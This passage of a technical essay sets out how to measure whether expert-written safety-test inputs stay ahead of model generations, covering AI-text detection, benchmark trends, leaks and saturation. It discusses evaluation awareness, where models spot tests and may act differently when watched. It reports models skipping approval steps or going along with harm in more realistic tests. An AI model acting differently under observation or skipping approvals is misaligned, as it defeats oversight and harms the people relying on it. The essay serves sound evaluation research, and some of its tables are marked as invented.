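She would have several generations of models write memos for the same tasks and train a program to predict from a memo's features which generation wrote it. This is a fitted version of the earlier calculation with objections and jokes. Training on several generations makes the program less dependent on the peculiarities of any one model. She would leave the newest generation out of the training and check whether its memos score higher than those of all the older ones. If they don't, she has no reason to use the measure for the next generation, because it failed to predict one that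 already exists.

Only then would she score the philosopher's memos. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Author | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 1.1 |
| Generation 2 | 2.0 |
| Generation 3 | 2.9 |
| Generation 4 (left out of the training) | 3.7 |
| Law students | 1.6 |
| Philosopher | 4.6 |

The philosopher's average of 4.6 is about one generation beyond the newest. The program has seen no human writing and might give any human memo an extreme score, so the law students serve as a check. If they had also scored 4.6, the measure would probably be responding to human style. An ordinary discriminator might separate both groups from generation 4 with perfect accuracy without showing that the philosopher scores above it and the students below it.

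An average can hide differences between individual memos, so the tester should also count how many of the philosopher's memos score above nearly all of generation 4's. She also has to check which features of the memos the measure relies on. Newer models may write longer memos or use different stock phrases, and a long-winded philosopher's memos could then appear to come from a later generation. Fixing the length and having one model reword every memo would remove some of these trends.

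Measuring how far apart two sources are would be a poor substitute for measuring the direction in which they differ. Baidya and colleagues measured how far five models' texts lay from ChatGPT's in a detector's internal representation, expecting detectors trained on ChatGPT's text to do worse on the more distant models. On all three measures of distance, the detectors instead tended to do worse on the closer models, though only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. The two models closest to ChatGPT, both from the Qwen family, caused some of the largest drops in performance.

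### Readers and programs that detect AI writing

People vary widely in how well they can tell human writing from model writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether a person or a model wrote each of 300 short non-fiction articles, in five batches of 60. Half the articles came from American publications, and the other half were model-written counterparts with the same titles and subtitles.

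Four readers who never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch, but labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI. They were hardly better than chance, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones as AI. Over all five batches, their majority vote was wrong about one article in 300.

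The researchers first noticed one frequent user who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, and all four did well. Experience therefore probably explains the result, although five people are too few to show how common the skill is. The avid readers who struggled to identify machine translations of novels may have lacked that experience. Their task was also harder, since a translation takes its content from a human author.

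A single reader's failure to tell the sources apart is weak evidence that they are alike, because other readers may still succeed. One of the five experienced readers caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the AI articles in the fourth batch, and this reader's rate fell to 17%. In the fifth, o1-pro was instructed to make its writing seem human, and the reader caught none, while the other four caught 87% to 100%. According to Russell and colleagues, the reader who failed had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

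The readers' explanations also show why detecting AI text is a poor way to judge its quality. Their most common clue was vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", which they took as signs of AI. They also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings, and that journalists repeat "says" where models vary it with "notes" and "explains". Some commented on originality, which would matter to a tester, but readers could usually identify the author without it.

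The models in that study date from 2024. Its results therefore don't show whether the same readers could recognise the best writing of 2026.

Detection programs can match experienced readers under favourable conditions. In Russell and colleagues' study, one version of Pangram, a commercial detector, caught as many AI articles as the majority vote of five readers. Other detectors did poorly on the o1-pro articles meant to seem human. GPTZero caught 47% of them, and Binoculars, an open-source detector, caught 7%.

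Baidya and colleagues tested how well detectors work on new material, using two collections of answers to questions. One contained answers by people and ChatGPT, and the other contained answers by people and Mistral-7B, a small open model. Their strongest detector had an AUROC of 0.9994 when they trained and tested it on the ChatGPT collection. On the other collection, its AUROC was still 0.974, but its accuracy fell from 97% to 80% because it labelled too many human answers as AI. Performance fell less when only the model that wrote the answers changed. For the tester, this means training a discriminator on memos, since one trained on news articles or forum answers may fail for reasons unrelated to the philosopher. The generators were again old or small, so the near-perfect scores may not hold for current models.

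Lightly rewording a memo to hide who wrote it could make AI authorship easier to detect. Baidya and colleagues had a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lightly rewrite 200 AI answers from each collection to vary the sentence length and sound less formal. They then tested five detectors on both collections. In nine of the ten comparisons, the rewritten answers were easier to distinguish from human ones than the originals were. They claim that light rewriting never reduced detectability, but in the remaining comparison a detector's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951. After a second, much heavier rewrite, eight of the ten scores were lower than for the original answers, though most detectors still did far better than chance.

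Baidya and colleagues think the rewriting model added its own habits to the text, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. Paraphrasing didn't fool Russell's experienced readers either. Their majority vote was right about all 60 articles in the paraphrased batch. If the tester wants judges or a classifier to ignore style, she should have the same model reword both the philosopher's memos and the generator's, because rewording only one set could replace the old giveaway with a new one.

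### When the target model recognises a test

If the target model holds the payment after reading the philosopher's memo, it may be following the approval rule, or it may have realized from the invented supplier names and oddly tidy files that it was being tested. A model that thinks the money isn't real might also pay an invoice it would otherwise have held. If suspecting a test changes the model's decision in either direction, the tester doesn't learn how it behaves at work.

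Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which other researchers changed internal signals associated with this awareness, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed too. So the concern has some experimental support, although those experiments don't show how much the tester's invoice results would change.

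The simplest measure is how often a model remarks, without prompting, that it may be in a test. This probably gives too low a figure, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The alternative is to ask the model directly, but Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that the resulting figure is closer to an upper limit, since a model may be able to spot a test when asked and never think about it otherwise.

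The target model is given two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and must pick the more realistic one, with no ties allowed. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test transcript. If the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, the rate would be 50%. A rate of 10% means that it picked the real transcript in 90% of pairs.

A realism win rate also gives a minimum distance between tests and real use, but the earlier formula needs adjusting because the model sees one transcript of each kind. When two sources are a distance t apart, we can treat each as drawing from a shared pool of texts with probability 1 − t and from its own material otherwise. Both transcripts come from the shared pool with probability (1 − t)², and then the model can only guess. The win rate w is therefore at least (1 − t)²/2, which gives

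t ≥ 1 − √(2w)

At a win rate of 10%, the distance is at least 0.55.

### How realistic current tests are

Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor receives a short instruction about what to test, then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target uses. The researchers ran 149 of these instructions on four target models and compared the transcripts with real chats and coding sessions.

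They then tried to make the tests more realistic. Before each of its moves, the auditor wrote four candidates. A copy of the target model criticised each one, the auditor revised it, and the two repeated this once. The copy then compared versions in pairs and chose the one that looked most like real use.

| Target model | Realism win rate, before → after | Minimum distance, before → after | Cost per test, before → after |
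|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 0.55 → 0.28 | $0.93 → $19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 0.80 → 0.63 | $1.44 → $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.86 → 0.65 | $1.53 → $28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 0.47 → 0.32 | $0.83 → $24 |

The minimum distances follow from the formula, assuming the 40 real transcripts are typical of real use. The costs come from a subset of 50 instructions and exclude the extra expense that a software fault added to the actual runs. Even without that expense, each improved test cost 18 to 29 times as much as an ordinary one, yet Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the real transcript more than nine times out of ten.

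Generating more candidates without criticism barely helped, but more rounds of criticism did help. This makes sense if every candidate contains the same giveaway, since choosing among them can't remove it. With the invoice memos, by contrast, picking the best of ten drafts could overturn the expert's lead.

A higher win rate isn't always better. In a separate experiment with an older and weaker target, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 66% to 83%. Haiku picked the test as the more realistic transcript so often that reversing its answers would have identified the test correctly in 83% of pairs. The tests were still distinguishable from real use, but Haiku misread the difference. That may be good enough for a tester who only wants the target to take her test seriously.

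More realistic tests also produced different behaviour. Concerning behaviour, as rated by the researchers, increased in the two Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell in GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 sometimes skipped approval steps, which is the failure the invoice test is designed to detect.

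The revised tests were also subtler and longer, and introduced the harmful element more gradually, so the models may have been responding to the content. The results therefore don't establish that the models behaved better in the cruder tests because they suspected they were being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings, with less encouragement to misbehave, reduced sabotage to almost nothing. A tester can't assume that realism will shift results in a particular direction.

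Li and colleagues' benchmark is broader, with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models judged each transcript on its own. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. This means that if we paired a random test transcript with a random real one, the models would rate the test as more real 11% to 24% of the time. The newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors, so tests that seem realistic today may be easier to recognise next year.

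Some of that performance may come from the mix of transcripts. About 76% of the tests were chats, compared with 56% of the real transcripts, and the rest were longer sessions in which a model used tools. Simply calling every chat a test and every tool session real would give an AUROC of about 0.60. The models did much better, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for judging them.

The choice of real transcripts also matters. Li and colleagues had six models judge real sessions involving each of the six, and found that which model was in the session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every company's models rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most real. A tester who compares her invoice test with real sessions from another company's model could therefore get a misleading rate. Li and colleagues recommend using real sessions from the target model's own family.

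### Separating the task from its surroundings

A model might recognise the invoice test because the accounting software behaves strangely, or because nobody would normally ask it to do this. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and had records of their colleagues using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They summarised the real tasks and had models repeat them in a simulated copy of the same software.

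When the simulation and real use involved the same tasks, the models could hardly tell them apart. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulation contained opportunities to sabotage safety research, every model tested this way found it more test-like than real use, because those situations were unusual.

The models raised the possibility of a test less often when they weren't asked about it. Across all the scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. A tester who relied on these unprompted remarks would have missed much of what the models could detect when asked.

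Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, avoided most of the simulation by starting with real coding sessions. They cut each session at a natural point and had an auditor model continue it for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a situation such as finding a colleague's password in a nearby file. A judge model compared the results with other real sessions. The realism win rate was 42% for the 90 continued sessions, 43% for the original sessions they came from, and 29% for tests that the same kind of auditor built from scratch.

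A tester needs real sessions as a baseline, because even real sessions can score below 50%. The ones here scored 43% because they happened to look slightly less real than those in the comparison set.

The close match is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The 90 audits came from only ten original sessions, and the judge read transcripts that began with genuine work. Lim and Neo found that 92% of the variation in win rates was between those sessions, so the short continuations may have had little chance to change the verdict. They also used one judge for all three target models, so the results don't show what each target could have detected itself. Still, the targets rarely suggested that they were in a test. Across 900 continued sessions, they never stated it and seemed unsure in five, compared with one flagged session in 100 untouched ones.

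### When the memo gives the test away

In these studies, a model wrote or continued the transcripts that received realism win rates. Ahlqvist and colleagues used twelve hand-written instructions for their coding tests, but only the auditor read them. The results therefore don't show how the philosopher's memo would score.

The tester could measure this by adapting Lim and Neo's method. She would take real invoice sessions, stop each one before the target model opens its files, and add a memo. The target would continue from there, and a fresh copy of it would compare the full transcript with other real sessions. These rates are invented:

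| What the tester adds to a real session | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| An ordinary memo from the company's archive | 43% |
| The generator's memo | 37% |
| The philosopher's memo | 21% |

Here the archive memo makes almost no difference, so adding a file doesn't in itself reveal the test, but the philosopher's memo does. If the target also paid less often after reading his memo than after reading the generator's, the tester couldn't tell whether his argument was weaker or his memo had made the model suspicious. Her comparison would therefore need a realism win rate beside each payment rate.

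A good proxy input may be especially easy to recognise, because a closely reasoned essay on the purpose of approval rules is unusual among invoices. The tester could revise it using the target's criticism, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did with their auditor's moves, but their more realistic tests usually followed the instructions less faithfully. On a scale from 0 to 1, faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other three models. If repeated criticism from the target pushes the essay towards a more ordinary memo, the revisions may remove the argument that puts the philosopher ahead. The final version would also be partly the target's work.

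She can safely make everything around the memo more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues got part of their improvement by running the target inside real coding software, which raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate on coding tests from 9% to 21% without rewriting any instructions. The other models gained at most about three percentage points. For the invoice test, she could use real files from previous months and the company's own payment system with the final transfer disabled.

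Any suspicion the memo itself causes may be unavoidable. Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of suspicion does no harm if the same tasks occur in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. The target model might likewise mistake a memo from a future AI for a test when it finds one in a real invoice folder. But if such memos become common, models may stop finding them strange, and a target that once held the payment out of suspicion would no longer have that reason to hold it.

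## Comparisons repeated over model generations

A tester can get a first estimate of how fast the philosopher's lead is shrinking by rating him and several model generations on one scale. She can then repeat the comparison with each new generation to check whether the lead is shrinking steadily enough to predict when it will end.

Nobody is known to have done this with expert-written safety tests, so the clearest example comes from ordinary professional work.

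### Professionals against successive models

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work. The average task takes an expert seven hours. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's results come from this set.

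Graders from the same occupation as the expert compare the expert's work with a model's, both unlabeled, and pick the better one or call a tie. For its main results, OpenAI took three attempts per task from each model and had three graders judge each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so adding a model to the series requires about 2,000 hours of expert grading.

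The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

| OpenAI model | Released | Wins or ties against experts | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | −1.95 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | −0.61 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | −0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | 0.89 |
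| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 1.73 |

The first two percentages come from Patwardhan and colleagues, the next two from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), and the last from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues' updated *GDPval* poster, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, lists the top model at about 74%. That matches the 74.1% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2.

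In April 2026, OpenAI also reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These appear to be the most recent figures in the series. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its next flagship, do not include GDPval.

### What has to stay the same

A rising win rate measures the models' progress only if the tasks, expert texts, judges, elicitation method and rule for counting ties stay fixed.

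When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse against the experts. So if the tester rewrites her briefs between rounds, she may mistake a clearer brief for a better model. The philosopher's original memos also have to stay in the comparison unchanged. If he improves them after seeing the first results, she should score the new versions as a separate entry.

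Judges are harder to keep the same, because people leave and their taste changes as they read more AI writing. A model that OpenAI trained to imitate its graders agreed with them 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between two human graders. Switching from human judges to a model could still raise the win rate of model-written inputs, because the model may favour model-written text, as other model judges have. Whenever the tester changes judges, the new ones should regrade some of the old pairs so that she can measure the difference.

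The elicitation changed over OpenAI's series. The company notes that GPT-5.2 has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacks, so some of the jump between them may come from the tools. Smaller changes also raised GPT-5's win rate. More reasoning effort added up to 6.1 percentage points, and a prompt telling the model to check its work thoroughly added 5.

Giving every model generation the same simple prompt shows how much the models themselves have improved, but the tester also needs each generation's best work to know whether the expert is still ahead. Rerunning an older generation with the new tools shows how much of the gain came from the tools. The tester should save the test inputs each generation writes, because companies withdraw old models. For example, OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT three months after releasing GPT-5.2.

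A series can also rise because later models were trained on the test. Anyone has been able to download the 220 public tasks since 2025, so this may have happened, but we can't tell from the published win rates. OpenAI could check by testing the same models on the 1,100 tasks it hasn't released. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave private test sets more weight in its main index "to prevent gaming". The tester has the same reason to keep the philosopher's memos off the internet.

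OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results. It built the test, hired the graders and announces new scores when it launches products. But its first report ranked a competitor's model above all of its own.

### How ties move the overtaking point

OpenAI reported three versions of the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The dates in the last column come from drawing a straight line in log-odds between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

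| What counts as success for the model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro | Line reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% | Mid-September 2025 |
| Wins, with no ties | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% | Mid-October 2025 |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% | Mid-December 2025 |

The date when models overtake experts shifts by three months depending on whether ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Thinking is far ahead of the experts on OpenAI's headline measure, which includes ties, but its clear wins fall just short of 50%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that charts the public GDPval results, shows wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative, so readers can form different impressions of the same model.

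The share of ties also rose, from 3.3% for GPT-5 to 21.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Extra ties therefore account for more than half of the 32-point rise in wins or ties. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase. Graders may find it harder to choose between two good pieces of work, or the grading instructions may have changed between the tests.

Even the early figures are ambiguous. Patwardhan and colleagues define a win rate as the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's work better, and give GPT-5 39.0%. OpenAI later reported a similar figure for wins or ties, and 35.5% for clear wins. The paper's figures for GPT-5 and the older models in the same list therefore probably include ties.

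The model and the experts are level when the model wins as often as it loses. Counting ties as successes favours the model, since one that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50% would reach the 50% mark despite losing more often than it wins. If only clear wins count, the experts are favoured, because every tie is scored against the model. GPT-5.2 Thinking wins 49.8% of comparisons and loses 29.1%, so its win rate without ties is 63%, and the line crosses 50% in early October. OpenAI's 61.0% differs slightly, probably because graders in that version had to pick a winner.

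For a proxy set, however, counting ties in the model's favour gives a useful warning. When a judge rates the philosopher's memo and the generator's as equal, the generator has already written something as good as his. The tester should therefore track the share of comparisons the philosopher clearly wins, as well as the balance of wins and losses.

### Estimating the overtaking point from dates

With several dated results, the tester can fit a straight line to the log-odds as in the worked example, but with release dates in place of generation numbers:

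ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bt

Here P is the model's win rate, t is its release date in years, and b is the yearly improvement. The line crosses zero at t = −a/b, where P is 50%. A straight line in log-odds is better than one in percentage points because it can't predict a win rate above 100%.

The line fitted to the five OpenAI models in the first table rises by 1.86 per year and crosses zero in mid-July 2025. The 95% interval for the crossing date runs from mid-March to the end of November and contains every date at which the uncertainty band around the line includes zero.

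Reporting only July, when the trend line crosses parity, would be misleading because GPT-5 came out in August and still lost most of its comparisons. GPT-5 is well below the line, which averages over fast and slow periods of progress. Models are also released at intervals, so the first one past parity comes some time after the line crosses it. In this table, that model was GPT-5.2, released in December.

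More grading would barely narrow the interval. With 1,980 comparisons, the standard error of a model's log-odds is only about 0.07, even if results for the same task are correlated as assumed earlier for the memos, while the models typically fall about 0.4 from the line. Most of the uncertainty comes from uneven progress between releases, so adding generations would help the tester more than adding judges. She can add older generations now if they are still available.

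A line fitted in September 2025 to GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 alone would have crossed zero in mid-November, less than a month before GPT-5.2 came out. But three points leave so much uncertainty that the 95% interval excludes no date. A straight line in percentage points would have crossed zero in mid-January 2026.

The 5 points gained from the better prompt equal about 0.2 in GPT-5's log-odds, or around six weeks of progress on the fitted line. A tester who used a careless prompt would therefore date the overtaking point about six weeks too late. Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect, as it did in the literary comparisons.

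### Replacing the human baseline

Comparisons with experts become less informative as models win more of them. OpenAI's graders agreed 71% of the time, so the earlier formula for judges implies that each was right about 82% of the time. A model that did better work than the experts on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 is already at 84.9% with ties included. Graders probably agree more often when one piece of work is much better, so 82% isn't a firm ceiling, but future improvements may hardly show in the win rate. GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4.

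Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit because OpenAI could keep replacing the human baseline with work from increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis already runs a version that compares models with each other, called GDPval-AA. Models complete the 220 public tasks with the same set of tools, and other models judge their work in blind pairwise comparisons.

Artificial Analysis converts the results to Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected win rate is

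P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by nearly 150 points, which implies a win rate of about 70%.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000 points, replaced its single judge with a rotating panel of models, and raised the limit on a model's working steps from 100 to 250. Its later *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* drops the human reference point and instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Their intervals of about 25 points either way overlap, so their order means little. Because the scale is now set relative to a model, these scores no longer show how far any of the three is ahead of the experts.

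The version with a human reference gave much higher results than OpenAI's graders did. The *GDPval-AA v2* page on the online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, lists a launch score of 1531 for GPT-5.5. That is 531 points above the experts, which implies a win rate of about 95%, whereas OpenAI's human graders rated the same model as winning or tying in 84.9% of comparisons. The tools and the number of steps also differed, so the judges may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who used model judges to extend her series might conclude too early that the philosopher had fallen behind.

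A model's Elo rating can also change when the model doesn't. Claude Fable 5 fell from 1818 points in June to about 1756 in July on the same scale, according to systems-analysis.ru, which attributes such shifts to new models joining the ranking.

Replacing the philosopher's invoice memos with a strong model's would still let the tester rank new generators, but she wants to know how his memos compare. If she keeps them in the pool, she can compare new generators mostly with recent models and occasionally with him, and still read his position from the scale.

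### A prediction that others could check

ForecastBench, which tests how well models predict real events, published a projected date for models to match human forecasters. Because it covers forecasts rather than test inputs, it is useful here only for judging how far to trust such an extrapolation.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. A 70% forecast for an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. The institute also adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions, because not everyone answers the same ones.

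In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. If so, parity came at least four months before the central estimate and well inside the interval. But the interval was 25 months wide, so landing inside it was not a demanding test.

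The conditions had also changed. The models used for the original projection had simple prompts and no access to news. The top system in July, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Bastani and colleagues had warned that such methods would probably do better than their trend line suggested, so better elicitation may partly explain why the result came earlier than projected.

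The human baseline is even less certain, because superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the institute estimates how they would do on today's questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Failing to find a difference also doesn't establish equality. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, but those for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real gap is still possible.

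Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but only one still was by April. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company and has an interest in the outcome, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about early signs of parity. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with enough evaluations, some system will eventually pass the mark by chance. If 20 systems each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

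Others doubt that the test measures skill on questions taken from prediction markets, where participants bet on events. ForecastBench gave some models the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with it at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. If a model can get most of the way to the experts' score by copying a price, matching their score on those questions is weak evidence that it can forecast as they do.

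A comparison of forecasting skill still put people ahead of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended a trend from the forecasting site Metaculus to July 2026 and estimated a score of about 31 points for the best AI systems, against 36 for top professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that nobody has yet tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or statistical noise.

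The extrapolation predicted reasonably well when the published scores would meet, but it couldn't show whether comparing those scores was fair. The tester would face the same problem if the philosopher wrote his memos in 2024 and she estimated his standing in 2026 through a chain of intermediate models. She can avoid it by having judges compare his memos directly with each new generation's. If a model appears to overtake him, she should confirm the result with fresh tasks and judges, since she too will be testing many models.

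### Separate dates for separate kinds of work

Bastani and colleagues also projected that parity would come in June 2026 for questions generated from data such as economic statistics, and in March 2026 for questions from prediction markets. Both dates are earlier than the overall one, even though the overall score is an average of the two. This is probably because different models led on each kind of question, o3 on data and GPT-4.5 on markets, so no single model matched the best score on both. The institute says that AI systems matched superforecasters on data questions in May 2026, a month ahead of the projection.

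GDPval's average hid differences in the other direction. In 2025, the strongest models were close to parity with experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The philosopher's two-page memos might fall behind model-written ones well before a forty-page analysis would.

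We can convert such a gap into time using the fitted line. Suppose models win 50% of comparisons on average but only 27% for one kind of memo, which is 1 unit lower in log-odds. At the line's slope of 1.86 per year, they would reach 50% on that kind of memo about six months later.

The tester has to choose groups of tasks large enough to give a usable win rate. A GDPval sector has about 25 public tasks and 225 comparisons per model. With the correlation assumed earlier, a model's win rate in a sector is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A single occupation has only five public tasks, and the uncertainty grows to about 24 points, which is too much to tell when models overtook experts.

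She could use less data by fitting all kinds of memo together, with a separate starting level for each kind but one shared rate of improvement. That assumption of a shared rate is worth checking, because in the forecasting results the leading models improved by 0.020 a year on data questions and 0.015 on market questions. If models improve more slowly on memos about the purpose of a rule than on memos about contract details, a shared rate would put the overtaking point for the purpose memos too early.

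## Deciding that a set of expert-written inputs is obsolete

When model-written invoice memos match the philosopher's on average, the tester still has to decide what to do with his. Some of his memos may still be much better than the models', and the set may also have stopped working for reasons unrelated to how well models write.

### Four ways a set can fail

A set of expert-written inputs is obsolete only when models can write inputs that are as good or better. A set can become less useful without being obsolete if target models recognise it as a test, if it has entered their training data, or if they all respond to it alike, so that the tester can't use it to tell them apart. For example, a memo that leaked into training data may still be better than anything a current model would write unaided, even though the tester can no longer trust the results it produces.

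The tester checks for overtaking by comparing the memos with the best output of the strongest generator she can find, and checks for recognition by measuring a realism win rate.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for leaks that the company ran on a test of 500 coding problems from public software projects. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description and the official solution, and had 15 turns to get three other models to reveal details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the worst cases another judge confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of one problem's description and solution word for word when given only its ID. The tester could use the same method to see whether a target model can complete a distinctive passage from a memo.

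She should also keep some memos private. Epoch AI withholds some problems in FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, from OpenAI, which funded it. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the hardest problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with only 48 problems the comparison could have missed a moderate leak.

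If the philosopher's memos leaked into a generator's training data, the generator may imitate them well enough to appear to have overtaken him. If its memos match the leaked ones but are worse than ones he has just written, it is probably copying.

To measure how well a test still separates models, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use an index between 0 and 1:

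S = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

Here Δ is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, and SE is the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Suppose the best target model holds the payment on 97% of 300 memos and the fifth-best on 93%. If the memos count as 300 independent results, the index is 0.006, so the set separates the models well. But by default Akhtar and colleagues replace a test's size with its square root, here about 17, to stop very large tests from dominating their analysis. The index is then 0.75, which they class as high saturation. Switching between these settings changed the ranking of the 60 benchmarks they studied only a little, but just 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The tester therefore shouldn't rely on a fixed cut-off.

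A proxy set can also be useful when it doesn't distinguish between models. If every target model holds every payment after reading memos that no current model could write, the result is some reassurance about all of them.

### Two benchmark retirements

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test it had checked for leaks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one problem's automatic check required a function with a specific name that the problem description didn't mention.

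By that count, at least 82 of the 500 problems were nearly impossible to solve without having seen the answers, so a model that hadn't could hardly score above 84%. The best models were already close to that score. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case by recalling the software's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training. Epoch AI's results page for the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

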